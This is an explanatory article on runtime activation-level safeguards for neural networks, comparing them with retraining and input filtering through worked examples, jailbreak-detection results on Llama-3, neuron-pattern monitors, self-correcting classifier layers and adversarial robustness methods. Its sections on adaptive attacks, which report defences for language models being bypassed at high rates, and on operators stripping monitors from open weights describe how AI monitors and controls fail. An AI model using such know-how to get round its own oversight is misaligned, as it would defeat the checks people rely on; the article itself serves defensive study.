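# Correcting a neural network's activations at runtime as a safety measure, compared with retraining and input filtering

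## Three places to put a safeguard in a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. People who deploy a network can try to make it safer in three ways. They can screen the input before the network processes it, change the network's stored parameters, or monitor the intermediate numbers the network computes while it runs and intervene when those numbers look wrong. An activation-level safeguard uses the third method. It can raise an alarm, stop the output or change the intermediate numbers, but it leaves the stored parameters alone.

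Such safeguards exist for image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel a picture by altering it imperceptibly, and for large language models, which a user can jailbreak by wording a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs detectors of this type in user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

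### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, usually written together as θ, and they then stay the same for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, depend on the input, so the network computes them anew each time. The activations of one layer form a hidden state, h. A forward pass is one complete run, in which the first layer processes the input x, the second processes the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output.

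A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. With a normalisation step left out, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at layer ℓ as

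h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ), where h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}).

The attention part, Attn, carries information from one token to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. The residual stream is a convenient place for a safeguard because a layer's output stays there unless a later layer removes it. A detector at a middle layer can read what all the earlier layers have contributed, and a vector added there is available to every later layer. However, later layers can also write to the stream after the safeguard has acted.

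### Acting on the input, the weights or the hidden state

An input filter leaves the network as it is and blocks some values of x. Input sanitisation also acts on x, but alters it, for instance by paraphrasing a prompt, and passes the altered version on. Retraining replaces θ with new weights; it includes fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make the model fail. An activation-level safeguard replaces a hidden state h with h + u(h), where u(h) is a correction that depends on the state itself. The formula comes from control engineering. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, wrote the ordinary step from one layer to the next as a function F_t and changed it to

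x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t),

with x_t for the hidden state at layer t and u_t for a correction worked out during the run. Ideally u is zero when nothing is wrong.

Other publications divide the field differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts defences by stage of the life cycle, so text filters, paraphrasing and detectors based on a model's internals all fall under deployment. *SafeRI* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, comes closer to the division above. It distinguishes training, which changes the deployed model globally, from guardrails, which act on inputs, outputs or the choice of tokens, and internal interventions, which modify representations or token distributions. Some methods are hard to classify under any scheme. *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), part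 of a tutorial at the computational linguistics conference ACL, includes circuit breakers, which target harmful activations by training an adapter. Circuit breakers count as retraining because the adapter amounts to a change in the weights.

A very small network is enough to show how the three approaches differ. It has two inputs and one hidden unit,

a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and its output is harmful whenever a exceeds 0.5. Suppose that a developer has three safeguards to choose from: a filter that blocks any input with x1 above 1, retraining that moves the bias from −1 to −1.5, and a clamp that lowers a to 0.5 whenever it is higher.

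| Input (x1, x2) | a with no safeguard | With the filter | With the new bias | With the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.8, harmful | 0.8, harmful | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | blocked | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 1.3) | 1.2, harmful | 1.2, harmful | 0.7, harmful | 0.5 |

The filter checks the wrong thing, so it misses both harmful inputs and blocks a harmless one. The new bias prevents harm from (0.9, 0.9), but it also removes the signal from the harmless input (0.7, 0.7), and a large enough input still gets past it. The clamp adds the correction u(a) = min(0, 0.5 − a), which is −0.3 for (0.9, 0.9) and zero for (0.7, 0.7), so it changes only activations above 0.5.

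The example overstates the clamp's advantages. A filter that blocked inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.5 would catch exactly the harmful cases, but only because it repeats the network's own sum, and nobody can write such a rule for a model with dozens of layers. Real retraining also adjusts far more than one bias, and it can include harmless examples to preserve the model's behaviour on them. More seriously, the clamp works only if a is the only unit that produces the harmful output. Suppose we add a second unit, b = ReLU(2·x1 − 1), and the output is harmful when either unit exceeds 0.5. On (0.9, 0.9) the clamp still brings a down to 0.5, but b stays at 0.8 and the output is still harmful. Something similar can happen in language models. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the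 model may also represent refusal in other ways.

### Warning, stopping and correcting

A safeguard that detects a worrying hidden state can warn, by recording an alarm or alerting a person while the output goes out unchanged. It can stop the output, either by ending the run or by substituting a fixed refusal. Or it can correct the state and let the run continue. These responses can be combined. For example, Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that pauses a reply halfway through, logs what it found and requests human review.

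*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector with and without a correction. For each prompt, the system prepares three "safe variants", which keep the topic but drop the request for harmful help, and compares the prompt's hidden state with theirs. If the states differ too much, the full system shifts the prompt's hidden state towards a refusal or, when the prompt looks harmless but sensitive, towards a helpful reading of it. The test used 2,416 jailbreak prompts against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Without any defence, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the unwanted output) was 41.56%. The version that only logged its detections left the rate unchanged because it didn't alter the replies. The correcting version lowered it to 1.57%.

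A warning protects nobody until someone acts on it, for example by banning an account or fixing the weakness. Stopping the reply is more direct, but a user whose harmless request sets off the detector gets no answer. Correction can give that user an answer instead of a refusal, but it may make the text worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful replies from activations and steers away from them. Steering sometimes made the text less fluent or more repetitive, and part of the measured drop in attack success may reflect worse writing. Corrections can also fail unnoticed because, as Barez and colleagues observe, no error message appears when a steering vector stops working.

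### Access, cost and ease of withdrawal

An input filter needs no access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API (a programming interface that returns only outputs) can put a filter in front of it. Retraining needs the weights, suitable data and a training pipeline. An activation-level safeguard can work without retraining the main model, but the software that runs the model must let the operator read the hidden states and, for correction, change them. Most customers of closed models therefore can't use one, which *TRACE* lists first among its limitations.

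Whoever runs the model decides whether a runtime safeguard stays on. Barez and colleagues point out that people who download openly released weights can leave out the filter. They can leave out an activation monitor just as easily. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so anyone who downloads them also gets the safeguard, but its effect can wear off. The same survey cites evidence that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a capability without removing it, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks may bring the behaviour back.

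Retraining takes computing, data and testing, mostly before deployment, and doesn't make the model more expensive to run afterwards. Filters and activation-level safeguards add computation to every request, and the amount varies widely between filters. Matching text against a list of patterns takes little computation but is easy to evade, while checking every exchange with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the system, Kramár and colleagues estimate. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, avoids most of that expense because the model has already computed the activations. Correcting activations can take more computation than detecting a problem in them. The design of Chen and colleagues solves an optimisation problem during each run, and they had to develop a faster solver to limit the delay.

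An operator can edit a filter's rules, adjust a detector's alarm threshold or switch off a correction between one request and the next, without changing the underlying model. Undoing retraining requires putting the old weights back into service, and revising it requires another training run and another round of tests, because changing the weights can affect the model's response to any input. This comparison follows from how the methods work, but actual turnaround times would depend on each company's release process. Activation-level safeguards also need maintenance, because they are fitted to one particular set of weights. A probe trained on one model's hidden states may give wrong results on those of its retrained successor, so it must be checked again for each new version of the model.

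### Thresholds, errors and attacks

A detector usually produces a score and flags an input when the score exceeds a threshold, τ. Flagging a harmless input is a false positive, and missing a harmful one is a false negative. In the small network, a detector that reads a would flag the harmless input (0.7, 0.7) with τ = 0.3 and miss the harmful input (0.9, 0.9) with τ = 0.9. It makes no errors with τ = 0.5, but only because a defines the harm in that network. In real systems, the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, so raising τ to reduce false positives increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

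False positives matter a lot because most users mean no harm. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about a hundred false alarms for each real attack it could catch. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set their thresholds. To the user, a false positive that blocks a request is over-refusal, which models also do without any added safeguard.

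Both error rates depend on the test set and on what counts as success, so single figures are hard to compare. Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the final reply was not blocked, whether or not its content was dangerous. Their correcting system blocked 22.05% of harmless prompts overall, but that average combines 5 of 1,356 prompts in one collection with 630 of 1,319 in another, which consists of deliberately hard cases. Llama-3 with no defence blocked 862 of the hard cases. On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text, let through far more attacks than the correcting system (26.61%) and blocked far fewer harmless requests (9.61%). The better choice depends on how much an operator minds each kind of error.

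The choice of attacker is the largest source of misleading figures. An oblivious attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed to take it into account. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes the difference using a classifier f and a detector g that guards it. The oblivious attacker only has to fool f, while the adaptive attacker must also keep the score from g at or below τ. Although adaptive attacks are harder to carry out, defenders should plan for them because details of a defence tend to become known. In the small network, an adaptive attacker who knows that the clamp covers only a would look for inputs that work through b.

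Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences for classifiers and got around all of them, although almost all had already faced some kind of adaptive test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied twelve defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we know which attacks were tested.

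### What a guarantee about a hidden state covers

Some activation-level safeguards come with a mathematical proof that holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet, but this ends this contest only if the proof also rules out harmful output. The clamp's proof shows only that the hidden activation a is at most 0.5 after clamping, whatever the input. To conclude that the output is safe, we must also assume that it is harmful only when a exceeds 0.5. This assumption is true by definition in the network with one unit but false in the network with two, which can produce harmful output even when a is within the limit.

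Nobody can write down by hand which hidden states of a language model lead to harmful text, so designers estimate the boundary from labelled examples. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns safety constraints from labelled hidden states, then modifies hidden states during the run so that they remain inside the learned region. A proof that they remain inside protects the output only to the extent that the learned boundary is accurate, and only if later layers and tokens do not reintroduce what the correction removed. Harm is also usually a property of a whole reply, most of which does not yet exist when the safeguard reads the first hidden states.

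## Neuron-pattern monitors and self-correcting layers in classifiers

An image classifier computes a score for every class it has learned and picks the class with the highest score, even when the picture shows none of those classes. Software usually converts the scores into probabilities, but a high probability is weak evidence that the answer is right. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 0.95. A car or an aircraft in operation has no correct labels to check such outputs against, so a monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the network's activations.

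### Recording which neurons are active

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that compares the activations for a new image with those for the training images. It reads one layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features, and records each neuron as 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise. The resulting string of bits is the activation pattern. After training, the developers run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly.

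The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for that class and raises a warning if none is within distance γ. For example, suppose a layer has six neurons and the stored patterns for "stop sign" are 110100 and 110110. The network classifies three new images as stop signs.

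| Activations | Pattern | Distance to 110100 | Distance to 110110 | Smallest γ without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 2.1, 0, 0.3, 0, 0) | 110100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.2, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.4, 0) | 100110 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1.5, 0.6, 0, 0) | 001100 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

With γ = 1, the monitor warns only about the third image. Of the 64 possible patterns, it accepts 2 with γ = 0, 12 with γ = 1 and 32 with γ = 2, so raising γ quickly makes it more lenient. The bits also don't record the size of each activation, so the first pattern would be the same if the first neuron had a value of 80 instead of 0.8.

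To make the check fast, Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which the number of lookup steps grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. These diagrams become impractical above about 200 neurons, so in a wide layer developers monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score.

They tested the monitor on two networks. One recognised handwritten MNIST digits and misclassified 1.19% of the validation images; the monitor covered a layer of 40 neurons. The other recognised German traffic signs, with an error rate of 3.27%, and the monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

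| Network | γ | Images that set off a warning | Warnings that were real errors | False alarms, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.84% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.57% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 0.41% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 29.59% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 12.08% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 4.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.08% |

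A warning is thus a much more reliable sign of an error at higher γ, but the monitor also misses more errors. Per 10,000 digits, the network makes 119 errors. The monitor flags 82 of these errors and 684 correct answers at γ = 0, but only 19 of the errors at γ = 2. The stop-sign results rest on little data. Their percentages fit a set of just 240 images, in which case the bottom row would represent six errors among eleven warnings. Neither test included an attacker or the unfamiliar objects that motivated the design, such as a scooter that the network mistakes for a car.

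Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee, which they contrast with the statistical claims of learned detectors. A warning always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within distance γ of the new image's pattern. This is true by construction, but a new pattern does not imply a wrong classification, and most of the warnings about digits were for images that the network had classified correctly.

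Later monitors kept more information about neuron activations. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes a monitor that stores a range of values for each neuron, which together form a box, and checks whether new activations fall outside it. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds boxes for past mistakes, and its monitor returns "uncertain" when an image's activations fall into both kinds of box. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules from neuron activations and uses them at runtime to predict whether the output is correct.

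A box can also support a proof about the output. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe how a verification tool analyses only the layers after the monitored one and tries to prove that no point in the box leads to an unsafe output. If the proof succeeds, the output is safe whenever the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee is conditional, but the system can check the condition on every input.

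### Small changes to the input

The monitors did less well outside standard image datasets. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, used them on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. Slight changes in daylight could push activations outside the stored set even when nothing unusual had happened, and the false alarm rate could reach an unacceptable 1% or so.

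His solution was to store every pattern that a slightly altered training image could produce. For each training image, an algorithm computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each monitored neuron's value, assuming that no pixel changes by more than Δ. If l is above the threshold, the bit is 1, and if u is at or below it, the bit is 0. Otherwise, the monitor stores a "don't care" symbol that matches either value. For example, if an image produces the pattern 110100 but the fourth neuron's value could range from 0 to 0.25 under such changes, the monitor stores 110–00, which also accepts 110000. The bounds may be wider than necessary, but they include every value the neuron could take under these changes.

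The monitor therefore never warns about an input within Δ of a training image. (The developers can apply Δ to the activations of an earlier layer instead of the pixels.) An input far from all the training images may also produce a stored pattern and so raise no warning. The proof does not show that the network's output is correct. The guarantee can even help an attacker, because if the network misclassifies a training image that the attacker has altered by less than Δ, the monitor is certain not to warn.

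On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while detection of darkness, construction sites and ice stayed roughly the same. Even 0.125% may be too high for driving, since it means one false alarm every 80 seconds at ten images a second, which the 2023 tutorial uses as a realistic figure. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind.

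### Reordering the class scores

A warning is of limited use to an unmanned aircraft that needs an instruction immediately. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a layer that corrects the network's output. The network and layer together form a self-correcting network, or SC-Net.

The main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system began as a two-gigabyte lookup table, too large for many aircraft, so researchers compressed it into 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and returns a score for each advisory. The networks only approximate the table, and 36 of the 45 violate safety rules that experts wrote for them.

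The SC-Net enforces rules of a particular form, called safe-ordering constraints. Each consists of a precondition P, which a program can check on the input, and a postcondition Q about the order of the scores. Q may combine comparisons such as y_2 < y_0 with "and" and "or". One ACAS Xu rule requires that "clear of conflict", which is class 0, must not receive the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Its postcondition is

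Q: y_1 < y_0 or y_2 < y_0 or y_3 < y_0 or y_4 < y_0.

Suppose that P is true and the network returns [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. Class 0 has the lowest score, so the output violates the rule, and the added layer corrects it as follows:

1. It collects the postconditions of all the rules whose preconditions are true and rewrites them as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons that must all hold. It tries the alternatives that let the current top class stay on top before any others. Here it might choose y_2 < y_0.
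2. It represents the comparisons as a graph with an arrow from the higher class to the lower one, in this case from 0 to 2. A cycle would require a score to be lower than itself, so the layer rejects any alternative that contains one.
3. It ranks the classes so that every arrow runs from a higher rank to a lower one, with the current top class first if possible. One such ranking is 1, 4, 0, 2, 3.
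4. It sorts the original scores into 900, 500, 300, 140, 100 and assigns them to the classes in that order.

The result is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. Class 0 is no longer last, and class 1 still has the highest score, so the aircraft gets the same advisory as before.

### Why the rule holds for every input

The proof has two cases. If the network's scores already satisfy the rules, the layer leaves them unchanged. Otherwise, the layer ranks class i ahead of class j for each comparison y_j < y_i in the chosen alternative. It then assigns the scores to the ranked classes in descending order, so class i receives a larger score than class j. Every comparison therefore holds, and together the comparisons imply every postcondition that applies to the input.

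The proof does not depend on the weights, the training data or the origin of the input. Even if an attacker makes the network produce arbitrary scores, the layer still puts them in a permitted order. The proof does require a way to break ties between equal scores, and the rules must all be satisfiable at once. If one rule requires y_0 < y_1 for x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y_1 < y_0 for x ≥ 0.5, no order satisfies both at x = 0.5. The layer abstains only when rules conflict in this way. The ACAS Xu rules never conflict, so the aircraft always receives an advisory.

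The proof is unconditional because the rule applies to the output scores, which no later layer can alter. Guarantees about hidden states, such as error bounds for corrected states and the learned boundaries of *BarrierSteer*, need an assumption that links the state to the output.

An answer can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. If the network wrongly ranks "strong left" first and the rules allow it, the advisory stays wrong. Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top class whenever at least one permitted order has that class on top. So if the rules never forbid the correct answer, the layer preserves every correct classification the original network made. When a rule forbids the top class, the layer has to change the answer. For example, one ACAS Xu rule allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain situations.

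### Test results and running cost

Leino and colleagues compared the SC-Net with ART, a retraining method that adds a penalty for breaking the rules during training. A penalty of zero proves that the network is safe, but training may never reach zero. Besides ACAS Xu, they used a task in which a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The task has 500 rules, each requiring the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around one input.

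| Task | Original network | Retraining with ART | SC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | 0 safe, 100% accurate | 36 safe, 94.4% accurate | 36 safe, 100% accurate |
| 9 safe ACAS Xu networks | 9 safe, 100% accurate | 9 safe, 94.3% accurate | 9 safe, 100% accurate |
| Vehicle collision, 500 rules | 328 proved, 99.9% accurate | 481 proved, 96.8% accurate | 500 proved, 99.9% accurate |

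The accuracy figures for ACAS Xu are biased towards the SC-Net. The original training data are not public, so the test labels came from the original networks, which therefore score 100%. A retrained network loses points whenever it changes an answer, even if the new answer is better. The SC-Net lost none because the test points happened to include no case where a rule forced a different top class. The safety results don't have this problem, and the collision task shows that retraining can fail to satisfy all the rules. However, the collision rules are based on the network's own answer at the centre of each region, so if that answer is wrong, the SC-Net enforces the mistake throughout the region.

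A third test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups. The rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. An ordinary network broke it on about 98% of inputs, and the SC-Net removed every violation without changing the top class.

The added layer took 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu, 0.77 on a small image network with about a million parameters, and 0.82 on ResNet-50, which has about 24 million. This added time depends on the rules and the number of classes, and hardly at all on the size of the network. Total running time still increased about twelvefold for the small image network and sixfold for ResNet-50. In the worst case, the number of alternatives to try grows exponentially with the number of rules, although adding rules made little difference in the tests.

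### Which rules people can write in advance

Nine of the ten standard ACAS Xu rules are safe-ordering constraints. The tenth sets a fixed limit on a score, which reordering cannot enforce. The preconditions are a more serious restriction, because a program must be able to check them from the input. In ACAS Xu, a program can check whether another aircraft is straight ahead because the input already contains the distance and the angle. With a camera image, a rule beginning "if there is a pedestrian ahead" would require the program to find the pedestrian, which is the task the network was supposed to perform.

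Newer output layers enforce more kinds of rule. *CAffNet* (2026) handles constraints of the form A(x)y ≤ b(x), where the limits on the output y can vary with the input x. The tenth ACAS Xu rule has this form. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear constraints by adjusting the output repeatedly. It can bring violations below any chosen tolerance, but this guarantee is also conditional, since it requires certain mathematical regularity assumptions.

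*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) deals with rules that link many outputs, such as the steps of a route. For a single output, its layer changes the probabilities slightly so that an allowed value has the highest probability. If a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule requires yellow, the layer raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.395. With many outputs, it works through them one at a time, using rules worked out beforehand to exclude any choice that would leave a later output with no allowed value. On 30×30 maps from the game Warcraft, every route it produced was valid. Approximate methods produced valid routes less than 7% of the time, and earlier exact methods ran out of time. On Sudoku puzzles, the method's outputs satisfy the encoded rules by construction, but it got only 66% of boards right.

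Correct answers can be guaranteed when a table already lists the answer to every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance with the full lookup table at every point of its grid. In the best designs, the networks matched at least 97% of the entries. A small table stores the remaining entries and overrides the network at those points, so the combined system matches the full table everywhere on the grid. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system takes up almost a thousand times less space than the full table. The guarantee covers only the grid points, and a real aircraft will usually be between them.

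No such table exists for a language model's replies, but people can still write rules about what the model is doing. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator combine elements such as "creating content" and "telling someone to click" into a rule against phishing messages, and edit the rule without retraining. A trained classifier detects each element from the model's activations, with an average detection rate of 95.5% in one of the paper's tests. If the classifier misses the instruction to click, even a well-written phishing rule may not trigger.

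## Self-healing image classifiers compared with adversarial training

A rule about class scores can't stop an attacker who alters a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it a dog, because no rule forbids either label. Developers have tried to make classifiers withstand such alterations, called adversarial perturbations, by retraining the network, cleaning the image before classification, and correcting the network's hidden states as it runs.

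### Training on worst-case images

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training tries to keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered every image. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this goal as a min-max problem:

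min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E is the average over images x and their labels, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause on an image, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the average of that loss. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so training software approximates it by changing δ in small steps that raise the loss while keeping δ inside S. Repeating this search throughout training takes a lot of computation.

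The developers must choose S before training starts. It usually contains every perturbation below a certain size, but there are several ways to measure size. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any of these numbers, ignoring sign. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, also ignoring sign, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

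The choice of norm matters because the inner maximum covers only perturbations in S. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number slightly, while an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker change twelve numbers from 0 to 1. Each of those twelve changes is about 32 times larger than the ℓ∞ limit allows, so training with that limit never includes them. Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, after training it against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, was 48.72% for ℓ∞ attacks but only 9.86% for ℓ1 attacks. It reached 58.8% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, probably because an ℓ2 perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by only about 2/255, well within the range used in training.

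They trained the network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss has two parts. One penalises wrong labels on the original images, and the other penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its worst-case altered version. A weight on the second part sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Here, TRADES lowered accuracy on unaltered images considerably, to 82.39%, compared with 94.71% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

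### Cleaning the image or adding noise to it

Purification is a form of input sanitisation that tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier processes the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, describe purifiers that run an optimisation on each image, often using a second network. One purifier adds random noise to the image, then uses a network trained to remove noise, which ideally removes the perturbation as well. It repeats this process ten times and averages the classifier's outputs.

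Randomised smoothing also adds noise but doesn't remove it. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Moving the original image a short distance changes the distribution of noisy copies only a little, so it can't change the vote by much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this observation into a tight guarantee. Suppose that the classifier returns the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

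R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

This certificate holds against adaptive attacks too, because the proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs in the ImageNet dataset against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. This limit is small. In a typical image of 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker would reach it by changing a single colour value by half its range, or all 150,528 values by a third of one brightness level each.

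Smoothing has other drawbacks. The base classifier must work well on noisy images, which usually means training it on them. Operators also have to estimate pA and pB by running the classifier many times, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certified region is always an ℓ2 ball when the noise is the same in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions, which give certified regions of other shapes. Developers can also combine smoothing with adversarial training, and the same overview reports that one such combination produced the largest certified ℓ2 regions of its time.

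### Correcting the state at every layer

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs no prior information about the attack and works on an already trained network. They borrowed the idea from chip design, where engineers add sensors and control circuits so that a chip can compensate for manufacturing faults. Their method assumes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images occupy only a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. The hidden states these images produce should then also occupy a thin part of each layer's space, and a perturbation will tend to push a state out of it.

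Chen and colleagues use autoencoders to estimate how far a state lies from clean data. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The autoencoder for layer t, E_t, is trained on states from clean images, so it rebuilds similar states more accurately than unfamiliar ones. One term of the training objective penalizes differences between the rebuilt state and the original, and the other penalizes wrong labels when the classifier continues from the rebuilt state. The estimate is the distance between a state and its reconstruction.

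During a run, the system looks for corrections u_t that bring the states back towards clean data without changing them more than necessary. It minimises the control cost

J = Σ_t ( ½‖E_t(x_t + u_t) − (x_t + u_t)‖² + (c/2)‖u_t‖² ),

while each layer computes its output from the corrected state, x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t). The first term is the reconstruction error after correction. The second discourages large corrections, and the constant c sets its weight. In control engineering, a cost of this kind usually includes a term for missing the final target, but here the target would be the correct label, which the system doesn't know.

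The method corrects the image itself, state x_0, as it does any other state. It is therefore partly a purifier, and its test results measure the combined effect of cleaning the image and correcting the hidden states.

A correction at one layer changes every later state, so the system can't simply choose the best correction for each layer separately. Chen and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, to break the problem into one smaller problem per layer. The solver works as follows:

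1. It starts with the obvious correction at each layer, u_t = E_t(x_t) − x_t, which replaces the state with its reconstruction.
2. It runs the network forwards with these corrections and stores all the states.
3. It works backwards from the last layer, keeping a vector p_t that records how a change in the state at layer t would affect the remaining costs. The last vector, p_T, is zero because there is no final target.
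4. At each layer, it adjusts u_t in several small steps to increase H = p_{t+1}·F_t(x_t + u_t) − L_t, where L_t is that layer's share of the cost J. This balances the layer's own cost against the costs of later layers.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new corrections, and after a fixed number of rounds it uses the final state to classify the image.

The same three researchers published an earlier version as *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021). Its solver updated each correction once per pass through the network, so n updates took roughly n times as long as an ordinary run. Croce and colleagues found that this version took 59 times as long to run as the unprotected network. The new solver makes ten updates at each layer before moving to the next, and the tests used only three full rounds. This is faster but still takes much more computation than a single forward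 pass.

### The part of a perturbation that survives

Chen and colleagues also derived a bound on the error that remains after correction. In the simplest case, the clean states at each layer fill a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, and every layer is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects its input and so preserves lengths. A perturbation z then splits into a part z∥ within the subspace and a part z⊥ at right angles to it.

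The correction has no effect on z∥, because moving along the subspace doesn't increase the reconstruction error. For the part at right angles, let s be its remaining size at some layer. The system minimises ½(s + u)² + (c/2)u², which gives u = −s/(1 + c) and leaves a remainder of αs, where α = c/(1 + c). Each layer multiplies the right-angled part by α again, so after t layers the squared distance between the corrected state and the clean one is

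α^(2t)·|z⊥|² + |z∥|².

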